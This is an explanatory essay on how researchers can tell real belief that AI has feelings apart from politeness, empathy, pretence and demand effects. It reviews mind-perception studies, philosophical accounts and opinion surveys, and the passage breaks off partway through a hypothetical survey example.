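# Do people really believe AI has feelings? Separating belief from politeness, empathy and demand effects in research

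## What it means to credit a machine with a mind, and what else can produce the same answer

People have credited computer programs with minds for about as long as programs have been able to hold a conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, by most accounts the first chatbot, and saw its users ascribe understanding to it. In 1976 he described this as "powerful delusional thinking" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*). Psychologists use the word anthropomorphism for the wider habit of attributing human qualities to things that are not human. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, many researchers have asked the public whether such systems are conscious or have feelings, and a good many respondents give answers well above zero. Those answers are hard to interpret because people can give them for reasons other than belief.

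A participant in an online study might talk with a chatbot for ten minutes, then rate the statement "It has feelings" at 40 on a slider from 0 to 100. This person may suspect that the chatbot feels something. But the same 40 could come from someone who found the chatbot friendly and did not want to be rude, or who guessed that the researchers wanted a high number. Others might feel sorry for a chatbot that had written about being lonely, still be playing along with the conversation, or use "feelings" loosely, as drivers do when they say the car hates cold mornings. Some participants have no opinion and leave the slider near the middle, and some have not read the statement. Another might be convinced that the chatbot feels but choose 40 because 90 would look silly.

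Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 adults in the United States to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness, and then on 20 specific mental states. The median rating for consciousness was 6, so half of the participants placed it at or very near the bottom of the scale, but a minority gave high scores that raised the average to 21.5.

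Even the meaning of a number on such a slider is uncertain. The consciousness scale in that study ran from "clearly does not have conscious experiences" to "clearly has conscious experiences", which reads like a scale of certainty. The scales for the other states ran from "not at all" to "very much", which reads like a scale of amount. A 40 for consciousness would then express doubt, while a 40 for fear or hope would mean a moderate amount of it. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, object that graded scales treat having a mind as a matter of degree, which is itself contested. Yes-or-no questions, on the other hand, leave no room for "I don't know". When Thellman and colleagues offered that option to 66 Swedish-speaking participants in a pilot study about today's robots, about a quarter chose it, so some of the 40s in other studies probably also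 mean "I don't know".

### Consciousness, sentience, agency and experience

"Feelings" is a vague word, and researchers usually ask about something narrower, such as consciousness or sentience. A system is conscious, or has subjective experience, if there is something it is like to be that system. It is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being could in principle be conscious without being sentient. Peters gives the example of a person looking at a white wall, whose experience need not be pleasant or unpleasant. People often confuse the two concepts, but it matters which one a respondent had in mind because many philosophers hold that sentience is enough to give a being moral status.

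The most common rating scales in this field go back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The researchers collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which respondents compared 13 characters in pairs, including a frog, a family dog, a five-year-old girl, a dead woman, God and a social robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. A factor analysis, which identifies ratings that rise and fall together, found two groups of capacities that accounted for nearly all the variation. The researchers called the first group experience, which covers sensing and feeling, especially hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. They called the second agency, which covers planning and acting, and includes self-control, memory and morality. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience.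 They also thought characters high in agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and found it more painful to imagine harming characters high in experience.

*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) gives the exact wording of the survey items. For fear, respondents judged which character was more capable of "feeling afraid or fearful"; for self-control, which was more capable of "exercising self-restraint over desires, emotions, or impulses". The item for consciousness, "having experiences and being aware of things", had almost equal loadings (roughly, correlations) on the two dimensions, .71 on experience and .69 on agency. A single question about machine consciousness is therefore ambiguous, because a respondent may say yes while thinking of a machine that registers its surroundings, not one that feels. The original method also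 produced only rankings, so placing Kismet above the dead woman on fear did not mean a respondent thought Kismet feels any. Respondents also read a description of Kismet that mentioned "his own signals", which slightly encouraged them to see Kismet as someone rather than something.

Later researchers asked for direct ratings instead of comparisons. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) measured experience with two questions, including "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?", and agency with two more, about making plans and self-control. Participants answered each on a scale from 0 to 100. On scales of this kind, AI's ratings on the two dimensions differ widely. Participants in a study by Colombatto and colleagues gave ChatGPT an average of 59 on capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and 12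 on those related to experience. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) conclude that crediting a system with competence or agency does not automatically imply crediting it with experience. A headline that people "see a mind" in AI may therefore be based entirely on answers about abilities such as planning.

### Being conscious, seeming conscious, and being called conscious

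*AI models as consciousness attributors* (Kang and Kim, 2026) distinguishes the ontological question of whether an AI system is conscious from the attributional question of whether people think it is. The answers can differ because people may respond to cues other than the properties that would make a system conscious. In an earlier survey that the paper describes, South Korean readers judged chatbot text to be more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, while displays of knowledge mattered less. A developer could quickly add such passages to a chatbot's replies. Discovering that machines are or are not conscious also wouldn't show what the public had believed beforehand.

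What people say can also differ from what they think. An attribution is any statement or act that credits an AI with a mind, whatever the reason for it. A person genuinely believes that an AI has a mental state if they take this to be true, and so also reason and act on it outside the study. (Usage varies, and Thellman and colleagues follow a philosopher who uses "attribution" only for the belief itself.) Attribution without belief is ordinary. In an example from Thellman and colleagues, a person says that Donald Duck thinks the chipmunks want to steal his pancakes, but doesn't suppose that there is a duck with thoughts. Peters complains that recent studies of AI nonetheless treat self-reports as a record of what respondents believe, although a range of attitudes lies between pretence and full conviction.

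### What else can produce the answer

A confound is something other than the belief under study that could produce the same measured response. Several confounds involve manners. Politeness to the machine means treating a computer with ordinary courtesy, which some researchers think people do automatically (the hypothesis that computers are social actors, or CASA). For example, a participant whom the chatbot has just thanked feels rude rating it as having no mind. Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of or that avoid offence. For example, a participant avoids a rating of 0 because it might seem cold to the researcher. Peters suggests a version specific to chatbots, in which journalists and companies describe these systems in psychological language so often that an unsure respondent may take "conscious" to be the correct answer.

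Demand effects are changes in response that occur because participants infer what the researcher expects or wants. Someone who answers the same question about feelings before and after a chat may conclude that the chat is supposed to change the answer, and respond accordingly. In the classic account, *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues in a study that convey its hypothesis. When Orne asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why. Others, who had first agreed to take part in an experiment, asked where they should do them. In a pilot study, participants were given about 2,000 sheets of digits to add up and were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. These were informal trials with three or four people in a group, but they fit Orne's picture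 of a "good subject" who wants the study to succeed and asks at the end whether they ruined it.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore for *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*. Participants were about two and a half times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even though the videos they compared were identical. The problem remains when there is no interviewer. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) reports that researchers often don't control for demand in computer-based studies because they assume automated procedures are immune. In one of its experiments, people who thought they were testing a research-based keyboard performed better with it, so demand can affect performance as well as opinions. A participant who rates a chatbot for a team that plainly works on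 AI consciousness has at least as many cues about what the researchers expect.

Other confounds arise when researchers study how people treat a machine. People can feel empathy at the look or sound of suffering without thinking that anyone suffers. A participant may hesitate to switch off a pleading robot much as a cinema audience winces when a cartoon character falls. Concern for the experimenter or the experimenter's property can also stop a participant from hitting a robot that looks expensive and that somebody would have to repair. Reluctance to harm a thing is therefore poor evidence of belief in its feelings. When Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be to harm various entities and how much moral concern each deserved, a rock averaged 11.7 out of 100, though presumably few respondents thought that rocks suffer.

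People who are pretending or speaking figuratively may describe a machine as if it had a mind without believing that it does. Pretending means treating something as true in play or imagination while knowing that it is not, as when the user of a companion app enjoys telling a friend that the chatbot missed her. Figurative speech is convenient shorthand and doesn't involve pretending. An office worker who says that the printer "wants" more paper would be puzzled if someone took it literally.

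Inattention means answering without reading or thinking. Yes-saying means agreeing with statements whatever their content, so a participant might accept both "the chatbot has feelings" and, later, "the chatbot has no feelings". Neither is rare in paid online samples. Ladak and colleagues excluded 133 of 1,108 participants for failing attention checks, and Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 of 500 for missing too many catch questions, which anyone following the task gets right.

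### Why the push can go either way

Most of these examples raise the 40, but confounds can also lower answers, so a researcher can't treat every survey figure as an upper limit on belief. Social desirability can lead a participant who half suspects that the chatbot has feelings to answer 5, because 60 would sound gullible. Demand effects can also reverse. Orne thought they were strongest when participants pick up the purpose of a study without quite noticing. When the purpose is blatant, he thought, participants tend to "lean over backwards to be honest" and err in the other direction.

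Later work supports Orne. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately manipulated what participants thought the hypothesis was. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. But the effects varied widely, and the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. Researchers therefore cannot isolate belief by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

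Saying that AI has no feelings is no more reliable as evidence of belief than saying that it does. Peters describes a user who sincerely says that chatbots are not conscious but still feels guilty after insulting one. The guilt might come from a belief that the user does not recognise or would rather not admit. It might also come from empathy or habit, in which case the denial was accurate.

### How a control works

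A control tests one of these explanations at a time by changing the suspected confound, holding everything else fixed and checking whether the response changes. To test whether demand explains the 40, researchers could tell one group of participants that they expect high ratings and another that they expect low ones, while keeping the chatbot, statement and slider the same. If the groups average 42 and 38, demand of that strength can explain very little of the original rating. If they average 60 and 20, the original 40 is very weak evidence of what participants believe. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) uses this procedure, and a World Bank blog post on the work describes the paired instructions. Across 11 standard tasks, the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which the researchers interpret as a sign that typical demand effects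 are modest. However, those tasks concerned matters such as risk, patience and sharing money. Most people have long practice in deciding how to treat money and very little in deciding whether software feels, so their answers about chatbots may be easier to influence.

Another kind of control is a control target, an object or character that nobody thinks has a mind, which people rate using the same procedure as for the AI. Ladak and colleagues included a plate, a rock and a hard drive among their 26 entities. The plate averaged 3.6 out of 100 on the capacity for pain and pleasure, which shows how far above zero an average rating can be when there is presumably no belief at all. ChatGPT's score on the same questions did not differ reliably from that of the rock or the hard drive. Without those objects for comparison, a reader might have taken ChatGPT's low but positive score as a sign of faint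 belief in its feelings. Jennie, a robotic puppy, averaged 16.9, clearly above all three objects, so careless use of the slider cannot fully explain its score. Empathy or play still could, since a whimpering puppy, unlike a plate, invites both.

Holding everything else fixed is difficult. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, some participants rated ChatGPT's mind first, while others first took a quiz with advice they believed came from ChatGPT. The quiz-first group gave higher consciousness ratings, 24 against 19, though the evidence for a real difference was weak. Even a solid difference would be ambiguous, because the quiz gave people a sense of dealing with ChatGPT and may also have given them an idea of what the study was about.

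A change in response does not prove that belief was absent, either. If a result falls from 40 to 25 once participants no longer feel they owe the chatbot any courtesy, politeness accounts for 15 points and the other 25 still need explaining. Researchers can also ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was for. In one of Orne's early experiments, the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. But Orne also warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants avoid revealing how much they know because they suspect it will spoil their data, and experimenters avoid probing because they do not want to lose the data.

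## Theories of what people mean when they say an AI feels

Suppose a researcher has controlled for politeness and demand effects, and 25 of the original 40 points on the slider remain. Several states of mind besides belief could produce those points, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about which of them are common. Their favourite example is a 1944 study by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed people a short silent film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. When asked what had happened, nearly all the viewers told a story about characters with motives. A viewer might say that the big triangle was angry and that the circle was afraid of it. Presumably nobody thought that a circle on a screen could feel fear, but the viewers weren't lying or being polite either.

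### Ten attitudes behind the same sentence

Peters asks which attitude people have when they make an attribution such as "ChatGPT is conscious". Attributions can be direct, like this one, or indirect, as in "it cares about me". They can also be public or private, which matters because someone writing in a diary has no audience to please.

The attitudes differ mainly in two kinds of commitment. Practical commitment is a readiness to keep saying something. Epistemic commitment is the extent to which a person treats it as true in their own thinking, by drawing conclusions from it, basing decisions on it and holding on to it despite contrary evidence. A press officer can have a strong practical commitment to a claim and no epistemic commitment to it. A user who believes that a chatbot feels, but never says so for fear of ridicule, has epistemic commitment without practical commitment. Peters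 lists ten attitudes, roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest, but warns that they don't form a single scale.

People can say that an AI is conscious without treating it as true in their own thinking. In *strategic pretence*, they say it because it is useful. For example, the makers of the companion app Replika advertise it as an "empathetic friend" but say on a help page that it is not sentient. Their pretence serves to sell the app, unlike the playful pretence of a child or a film-goer. In *conformist affirmation*, a respondent gives whatever answer seems to be expected and may not remain committed to it after the survey.

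*Allegiance affirmation* means saying something to show loyalty to a group, which political scientists call expressive responding. Some American conservatives who agreed that Barack Obama was the Antichrist may have been declaring which side they were on, since, as Peters points out, they did not panic. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks looked for the same behaviour by showing Americans photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asking which contained more people. Some Trump voters chose the visibly emptier one. A member of a Replika forum could likewise insist that the chatbots are conscious to show loyalty to the other members, even though most people outside the forum would disapprove.

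*Imaginative affirmation* is the playful kind of pretence. *Acceptance*, which Peters takes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, goes further. Accepting a claim means using it as a premise for reasoning and action without judging it to be true, as engineers do with Newtonian mechanics. People can choose to accept a claim, though they generally can't choose to believe one. For example, someone who has no idea whether chatbots feel might decide to treat them as if they did, because being cruel by mistake is worse than being kind unnecessarily.

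The other five attitudes are kinds of belief. A person with *in-between belief* sincerely says that the chatbot is conscious, but some of their reactions don't fit that claim. A newcomer with *unbiased belief* takes a chatbot's fluent conversation as evidence of a mind and would change their view on learning more. A person with *biased belief* explains away contrary evidence because of a motive such as the wish for companionship. *Non-bizarre* and *bizarre delusions* are harmful convictions that hardly respond to evidence.

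Peters treats persistence as part of epistemic commitment, and so ranks stubborn beliefs above open-minded ones. This combines how widely someone acts on a belief with how hard the belief is to dislodge, which a researcher would want to keep separate. A person could organise their week around a chatbot's supposed feelings and still quickly give up the belief after reading a good explanation of how the system works.

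### How behaviour could tell them apart

Peters offers the list as a framework for experiments but does not run any. Some of the differences should be observable, though. A conformist's answer should change with the audience. They should be less likely to say that an AI feels when they answer anonymously or when the wording makes "no" sound like the expected reply, and their answer should not affect what they do at home. An answer given out of allegiance to a group should stay the same across surveys and become firmer in front of fellow members, but the person should not draw inferences from it. For example, a forum member who says that AI companions suffer when users ignore them, and then ignores one for a month without concern, has probably not been reasoning from the claim.

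Imaginative affirmation of an AI's feelings should stop when the pretense ends. A user who has spent the evening consoling a seemingly heartbroken chatbot can afterward calmly tell a friend that it's a program.

Acceptance is the difficult case to measure, because someone who accepts that chatbots feel may act just as a believer would. Researchers can separate the two by testing what changes their behaviour. If being kind to the chatbot required large sacrifices, someone who accepted its feelings out of caution would have a reason to stop treating it as conscious, even without learning anything new about it. A believer might also stop being kind, but would still think that it feels. Researchers could also ask people how likely they think it is that the chatbot feels, since someone acting out of caution could answer 5 percent without contradicting themselves.

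### Mental language as a tool for prediction

People often predict what something will do by considering what it wants and thinks, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) say that researchers confuse this stance with other matters. They distinguish four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to robots, and whether ascribing them helps to predict what a robot will do. On their view, a viewer of the Heider and Simmel film can expect the big triangle to give chase because it is "angry" without having any opinion about whether the anger is real. They know of no evidence that such opinions affect how well people predict behaviour.

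Asking people directly whether a robot has a mind is risky, because they may say no even after describing its behaviour in mental terms. Thellman and Ziemke suspect that the question shifts attention from what the robot is doing to what robots really are. They also cite an experiment by Fiala and colleagues in which participants could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified" the location. Participants preferred "identified". When a survey offers only mental words, some people may therefore agree with them for lack of a better option.

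As a remedy, Thellman and Ziemke propose the false-belief task from child psychology. Someone moves an object while the robot is away, and the participant predicts where the robot will look for it. To answer correctly, the participant must reason from the robot's false "belief" about where the object is. The task is a good test of whether people use the idea of belief to predict what a robot will do, but they can do the same with a cartoon character, so it doesn't show whether they think the belief is real. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* notes that studies of the intentional stance also neglect whether participants think the robot is rational. A person could attribute desires to a robot but expect it to pursue them foolishly.

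The intentional stance better explains why people talk about an AI's wants and plans than why they give the statement "It has feelings" a rating of 40. The stance is a way of predicting behavior, and participants who rate that statement usually have no behavior to predict.

On a stricter view, to attribute a mental state to something is to believe that it has that state, so anyone who attributes anger to the triangle believes that the triangle is angry. People can say things they don't literally mean, but it is hard to see what it would mean to believe something non-literally. A viewer who calls the triangle angry without believing it probably has some other belief that makes the words seem right. They may believe that the triangle is angry *in the story*, just as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in the stories. An engineer who says that a robot "believes this is an apple" may mean that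 its object-recognition software has produced the output "apple". Other speakers may have no belief on the matter, or may accept the claim for the sake of prediction.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "attribution", but the stricter view is useful because it picks out a case that none of the ten attitudes on Peters's list covers. The engineer is sincere but is talking about something else. The same is true of a survey respondent who takes "feels" to mean "detects", and nothing in the respondent's manner would reveal the misunderstanding.

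### Depictions and make-believe

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, as they would a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. They use this to explain why people chat with robots as if they were people or pets, even though they know the robots are machines. A depiction involves three scenes. For the Heider and Simmel film, these would be the patches of light on the screen, the same patches taken as figures, and the scene viewers imagine, in which a bully chases a frightened victim. People can attend to any of the three and move quickly between them.

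Clark and Fischer give the example of a conversation between three Danish adults and Smooth, a robot that serves drinks. When Smooth said "Cheers!", a woman they call Beth lifted her glass and replied "Cheers", although Smooth has no arms to lift one. Moments later she tilted her head towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish, a language the robot had not used. That would have been very rude in front of a person. Clark and Fischer conclude that she had stopped attending to the character and was now dealing with a machine.

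Clark and Fischer's account allows for strong emotion. In *On depicting social agents* (2023), a reply to their critics, they mention that people cry at sad films and that Clark sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters on television. These feelings are real, but people act on them only up to a point. Nobody in the audience calls for help when Hamlet stabs Polonius, and on this view a participant who pities a pleading robot but doesn't try to save it is behaving the same way.

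Several critics of Clark and Fischer think that people see robots as more than depictions. Eng, Chi and Gray, whom Clark and Fischer quote, hold that people treat robots as real social agents, increasingly so as robots become more lifelike. Orgs and Cross argue that the robot Smooth took part in a genuine social interaction because it offered people something to drink. Seibt doubts that people always and only experience robots as depictions. Friedman and Tasimi suggest that people may see robots as genuine agents with limited minds and limited moral worth. That would explain Beth's behavior just as well, because people also talk about babies and dogs in front of them, though they certainly believe that babies and dogs have feelings.

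Clark and Fischer answer Eng and colleagues by arguing that if people "see" a robot "as" a real agent, the robot isn't one and must therefore be a depiction. This doesn't settle what people believe, because a person can mistake a depiction for the real thing, as visitors to a waxwork museum occasionally do. Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, separate the philosophical claim that robots are depictions from the psychological claim that people think of them as depictions. Only the psychological claim helps researchers interpret survey answers.

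Other critics think more general mental processes would explain the same behaviour without a special process for depictions. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, think Dennett had already supplied the solution, which is that people can switch between the intentional stance and the design stance. In the design stance, people predict what a thing will do from what its makers built it to do.

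Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, cautions that people may be unable to tell whether they are interpreting a robot as a depiction, so their reports may be incomplete or wrong. Clark and Fischer respond that immersion takes no extra reflection, since readers of a novel don't have to immerse themselves again at every sentence. But when people reflect less, it is harder to tell immersion from belief by asking them.

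According to *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025), the philosopher Fintan Mallory applies a similar idea to chatbots. He thinks that users engage in make-believe when they treat a chatbot's output as assertions. Make-believe comes in two forms. A child who pretends that a couch is a fire engine cares about the imagined content, whereas someone who says "look just above Orion's belt" uses the imaginary hunter only to point at the stars. Chatbot users who ask for facts are like the stargazer, because they imagine a speaker in order to learn about the world. They may not notice that they are pretending, but they can recognise the fiction if somebody challenges them.

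Magnus and colleagues accept Mallory's account of factual statements for the sake of argument, but deny that it works for apologies, because imagining that a chatbot is sorry teaches the user nothing about the world beyond the chatbot. The same objection seems to apply to "I feel lonely tonight". A user who plays along must be interested in the imagined character, as a child at play is interested in an imaginary fire engine. Mallory's account therefore fits someone checking a recipe much better than someone using a companion app.

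### Ironic and unironic attribution

The philosopher Henry Shevlin distinguishes ironic from unironic anthropomorphism. In *Behaviourism's Revenge* (2025), Shevlin describes talking about a sulky car or falling for Mr Darcy while reading *Pride and Prejudice* as ironic, whereas unironic anthropomorphism is sincere and literal. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) adds a test. If prompted to reflect, people would stand by an unironic attribution. Heider and Simmel's viewers would not stand by what they attributed to the moving shapes.

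Shevlin also treats risk as a sign of sincerity. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, sought legal representation for it and lost his job. It is hard to believe that he was playing. But willingness to take risks rules out only some of the alternatives to sincere belief. A person who merely accepted that LaMDA might be conscious could run the same risk as a precaution, and people sometimes give up a lot for a cause or a group. The risk Lemoine took, together with his repeated and plain statements, is better evidence of his belief than the risk alone.

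Shevlin adds to the depiction account a reason to doubt that the ironic attitude will last. Novels are not written to persuade readers that characters such as Mr Darcy are real. Developers of companion chatbots, by contrast, give them first-person speech, emotional language and techniques for building a relationship, so a user who wants to keep an ironic distance has to keep suppressing ordinary social reactions. This argument is plausible, but it is based on how the products work, and only repeated measurements of the same users could show how often play turns into belief. In *All too human?*, Shevlin allows that the line between the two is blurred, with attitudes ranging from confident make-believe through partial sincerity to full commitment.

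### Whether there is always a fact about what someone believes

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes "in-between" cases, people of whom it is inaccurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. For him, believing something means being disposed to say, feel, infer and do certain things. If a person has some of those dispositions but not others, there may be no hidden fact that decides whether they believe it. In the example Peters uses, a person sincerely professes equality and reasons accordingly, yet shows racial bias on tests of implicit association, which measure how readily people link two ideas. The AI counterpart is a user who sincerely says that chatbots are conscious but links them more readily with words such as "unaware". Researchers who survey belief in AI feelings usually assume instead that each respondent either believes AI has feelings or doesn't,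 or believes it with some degree of confidence, and that the problem is to find out which.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler describes similar conflicts but maintains that there is a fact about what the person believes. She coined the word "alief" for an automatic reaction that can conflict with a person's beliefs. For example, a visitor on a glass walkway high above a canyon trembles while fully believing that the glass will hold. Clark and Fischer connect the idea with perceptual illusions, such as hearing a ventriloquist's voice come from the dummy. The user Peters describes, who denies that chatbots are conscious but feels guilty after insulting one, may simply have an alief.

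When a user denies that a chatbot has feelings, how we should describe their belief depends on how much of what they feel and do conflicts with the denial. If the only conflict is a pang of guilt, alief (an automatic reaction that can contradict belief) explains it, and we can still accept the denial as what they believe. But if they also avoid subjects that "upset" the chatbot, worry about it on holiday and argue with friends who mock it, the denial conflicts with many of their other dispositions, and it seems arbitrary to let it alone determine what they believe.

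"Genuine" belief may therefore be a matter of degree in more than one respect. One is confidence, though a person who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that chatbots feel still has a definite state of mind. Beliefs also differ in how much of a person's reasoning they affect and in how they respond to evidence. Shevlin cites the philosopher Andy Egan's proposal that attitudes can be more or less belief-like and more or less imagination-like along many dimensions at once. Capgras delusion suggests this, since patients insist that an impostor has replaced a relative but often do not adjust their other beliefs to match. Shevlin uses the proposal to discuss whether AI systems have beliefs, but it applies at least as well to their users.

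The assumption that there is always a fact about what someone believes fits clear cases well. Heider and Simmel's viewers did not believe that the circle was afraid, and Lemoine apparently did believe that LaMDA was conscious. The assumption fits less well when someone had never considered the matter until a survey asked, and may form an opinion while moving the slider. It fits the divided companion user badly. Rueben's worry is separate, because people can have a definite belief and still report it poorly. For divided respondents, the percentage who "genuinely believe" depends partly on which dispositions the researcher counts as belief.

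### What each account predicts under pressure

A researcher can challenge a participant's claim that an AI has feelings by asking "do you mean that literally?", by presenting evidence that the system has no feelings, or by making the participant pay to act on the claim. Few of the theories include explicit predictions about how participants will respond in all three cases, but each implies some.

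| What lies behind the answer | "Do you mean that literally?" | Counterevidence | A cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | Backs down if "yes" is risky | Ignores it while the claim is useful | Pays while the claim earns more |
| Conformist affirmation | Gives the answer that now seems expected | Changes the answer if expectations seem to have changed | Drops the claim |
| Allegiance affirmation | Insists, especially before the group | Repeats the claim | Pays in public, seldom in private |
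| Depiction or make-believe | Says no | Agrees and may go on playing | Pays for enjoyment, not for rescue |
| Intentional stance | Says no, or has no view | Keeps using mental terms while they predict well | Pays nothing for the AI's sake |
| Another meaning of "feels" | May say yes | Sees no conflict | Pays nothing for the AI's sake |
| Acceptance | "I don't know, but I act as if it does" | Reconsiders if the risk now looks negligible | Pays in proportion to the risk |
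| Alief | Says no | Agrees and still flinches | Pays a little to avoid discomfort |
| In-between belief | Says yes sincerely | Gives way in some situations only | Pays in some situations only |
| Full (unironic) belief | Says yes | Revises, or explains it away if biased | Pays, if the person also cares |

Asking people whether an AI literally feels is most useful for identifying make-believe, since Mallory and Shevlin both expect people who are pretending to admit it. The question misses believers who are too embarrassed to say yes, and it wrongly counts people who use "feels" to mean "detects" as believers. Asking respondents to rephrase the claim would identify some of the people who mean "detects".

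People's responses to counterevidence are hard to interpret on their own. Someone playing a game may carry on as before because they never believed the AI had feelings, and so may someone with a delusion, because no evidence will change their mind. If respondents do change their answers after being told that experts reject AI consciousness, they may be open-minded believers who were persuaded or conformists who learned which answer is respectable.

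Sacrifices are harder to fake than statements, but people make them for many reasons. Theatre audiences buy tickets to see characters they know are invented, and a Replika user may pay to keep a companion because the conversations are pleasant. Refusing to make a sacrifice doesn't show disbelief either, since many people are sure that pigs feel pain and still eat pork. The most informative sacrifice would be one that makes little sense unless the AI might have feelings, such as giving up money to spare a chatbot distress that the giver will never see or hear about.

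## Opinion surveys: why one finds 67 percent and another 17

Figures for how many people believe that AI has feelings usually come from opinion surveys. Respondents lose nothing whichever answer they give, and researchers seldom ask them what they meant. The results also vary widely. In mid-2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States, and 67 percent saw some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experience. But only about 17 percent of Americans think that any current AI is sentient, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), which covers five waves of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for a probability in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, and the public's median answer was 5 percent. A fourth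 figure, one person in three, comes from *How the World Lives with AI*, a report by the Collective Intelligence Project, which consults people around the world about AI.

### What each survey asked

| Survey | When and whom | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | Mid-2023; 300 people in the US | Does ChatGPT have conscious experiences? From 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly yes) | 33% chose 1, 67% a higher number |
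| Colombatto and colleagues | July and August 2024; 410 US adults | The same | 43% chose 1, 57% a higher number |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024; 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers | How probable is it that an AI system now has subjective experience? | Public: median 5%, mean 16%. Researchers: median 1%, mean 12% |
| AIMS | Five waves, 2021 to 2026; 1,099 to 1,344 US adults in each | Is any existing robot or AI sentient? Yes, no or not sure | 18% yes in 2021, 17% in November 2026 |
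| CIP | 2025; more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds | Have you felt that an AI truly understood your emotions or seemed conscious? (paraphrased) | 36% yes |

The 67 percent includes everyone who chose 2 or more. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* explains that 1 meant absolute confidence that ChatGPT was not conscious, so a person who chose 3 was nearly certain that it has no experiences but is still counted.

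Colombatto and Fleming accurately described their result as "some possibility" of consciousness, but later descriptions were stronger. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two-thirds of people think AI tools have "some degree of consciousness", and quoted Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". However, someone can think an AI tool might be conscious without believing that it is conscious to any degree. Live Science reported that most people believe chatbots have conscious experiences just like humans. A later review, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, cites the survey as evidence of "high attributions of consciousness".

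Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience for their respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, while others gave the years by which they expected the probability to reach certain levels. The figures for 2024 therefore come from only 368 members of the public and 265 researchers. At least a quarter of these members of the public answered 0, and another quarter answered 25 percent or more. The researchers' median was 1 percent, but a minority gave high probabilities and raised the mean to 12 percent, which is much closer to the public's mean than the median would suggest. Only 6 percent of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not reveal that the survey was about subjective experience, which makes it less likely that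 mainly those with strong views on the subject replied.

The AIMS survey asked, "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist [year] are sentient?" It defined sentience for respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering" (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). The word "any" makes it easy to say yes, since one sentient machine in one laboratory would be enough. Besides the 17 percent who say yes and those who say no, many respondents are not sure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in the 2023 wave, 18.8 percent said yes, 42.2 percent said no and 39.0 percent were not sure. Together, the "yes" and "not sure" groups made up 58 percent of the sample, so a journalist could have reported that most Americans do not rule out sentient AI. That figure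 is fairly close to the 67 percent that Colombatto and Fleming found in the same year.

CIP's figure is the hardest to interpret. CIP reports that 36.3 percent of people "have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". This combines two questions, so somebody who once received a perceptive reply about a bad day at work can say yes without having thought about consciousness. A yes may also refer to a momentary feeling that the person later dismissed. CIP nevertheless summarises the finding as "One in three people believe that their AI might be conscious". Agnew, CIP's research director, lists some statements that survey participants endorsed, and several describe little more than good service. For example, 45 people agreed with "The AI was able to give the feedback I expected". If experiences like that lie behind many of the yes answers, the 36 percent figure is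 weak evidence of belief in conscious machines.

### One hundred people and four headlines

In a hypothetical survey, 100 people each state the probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. Thirty-three say 0 percent, 18 say between 1 and 5 percent (ten of them exactly 5), 32 say between 6 and 50 percent, and 17 say more than 50 percent.

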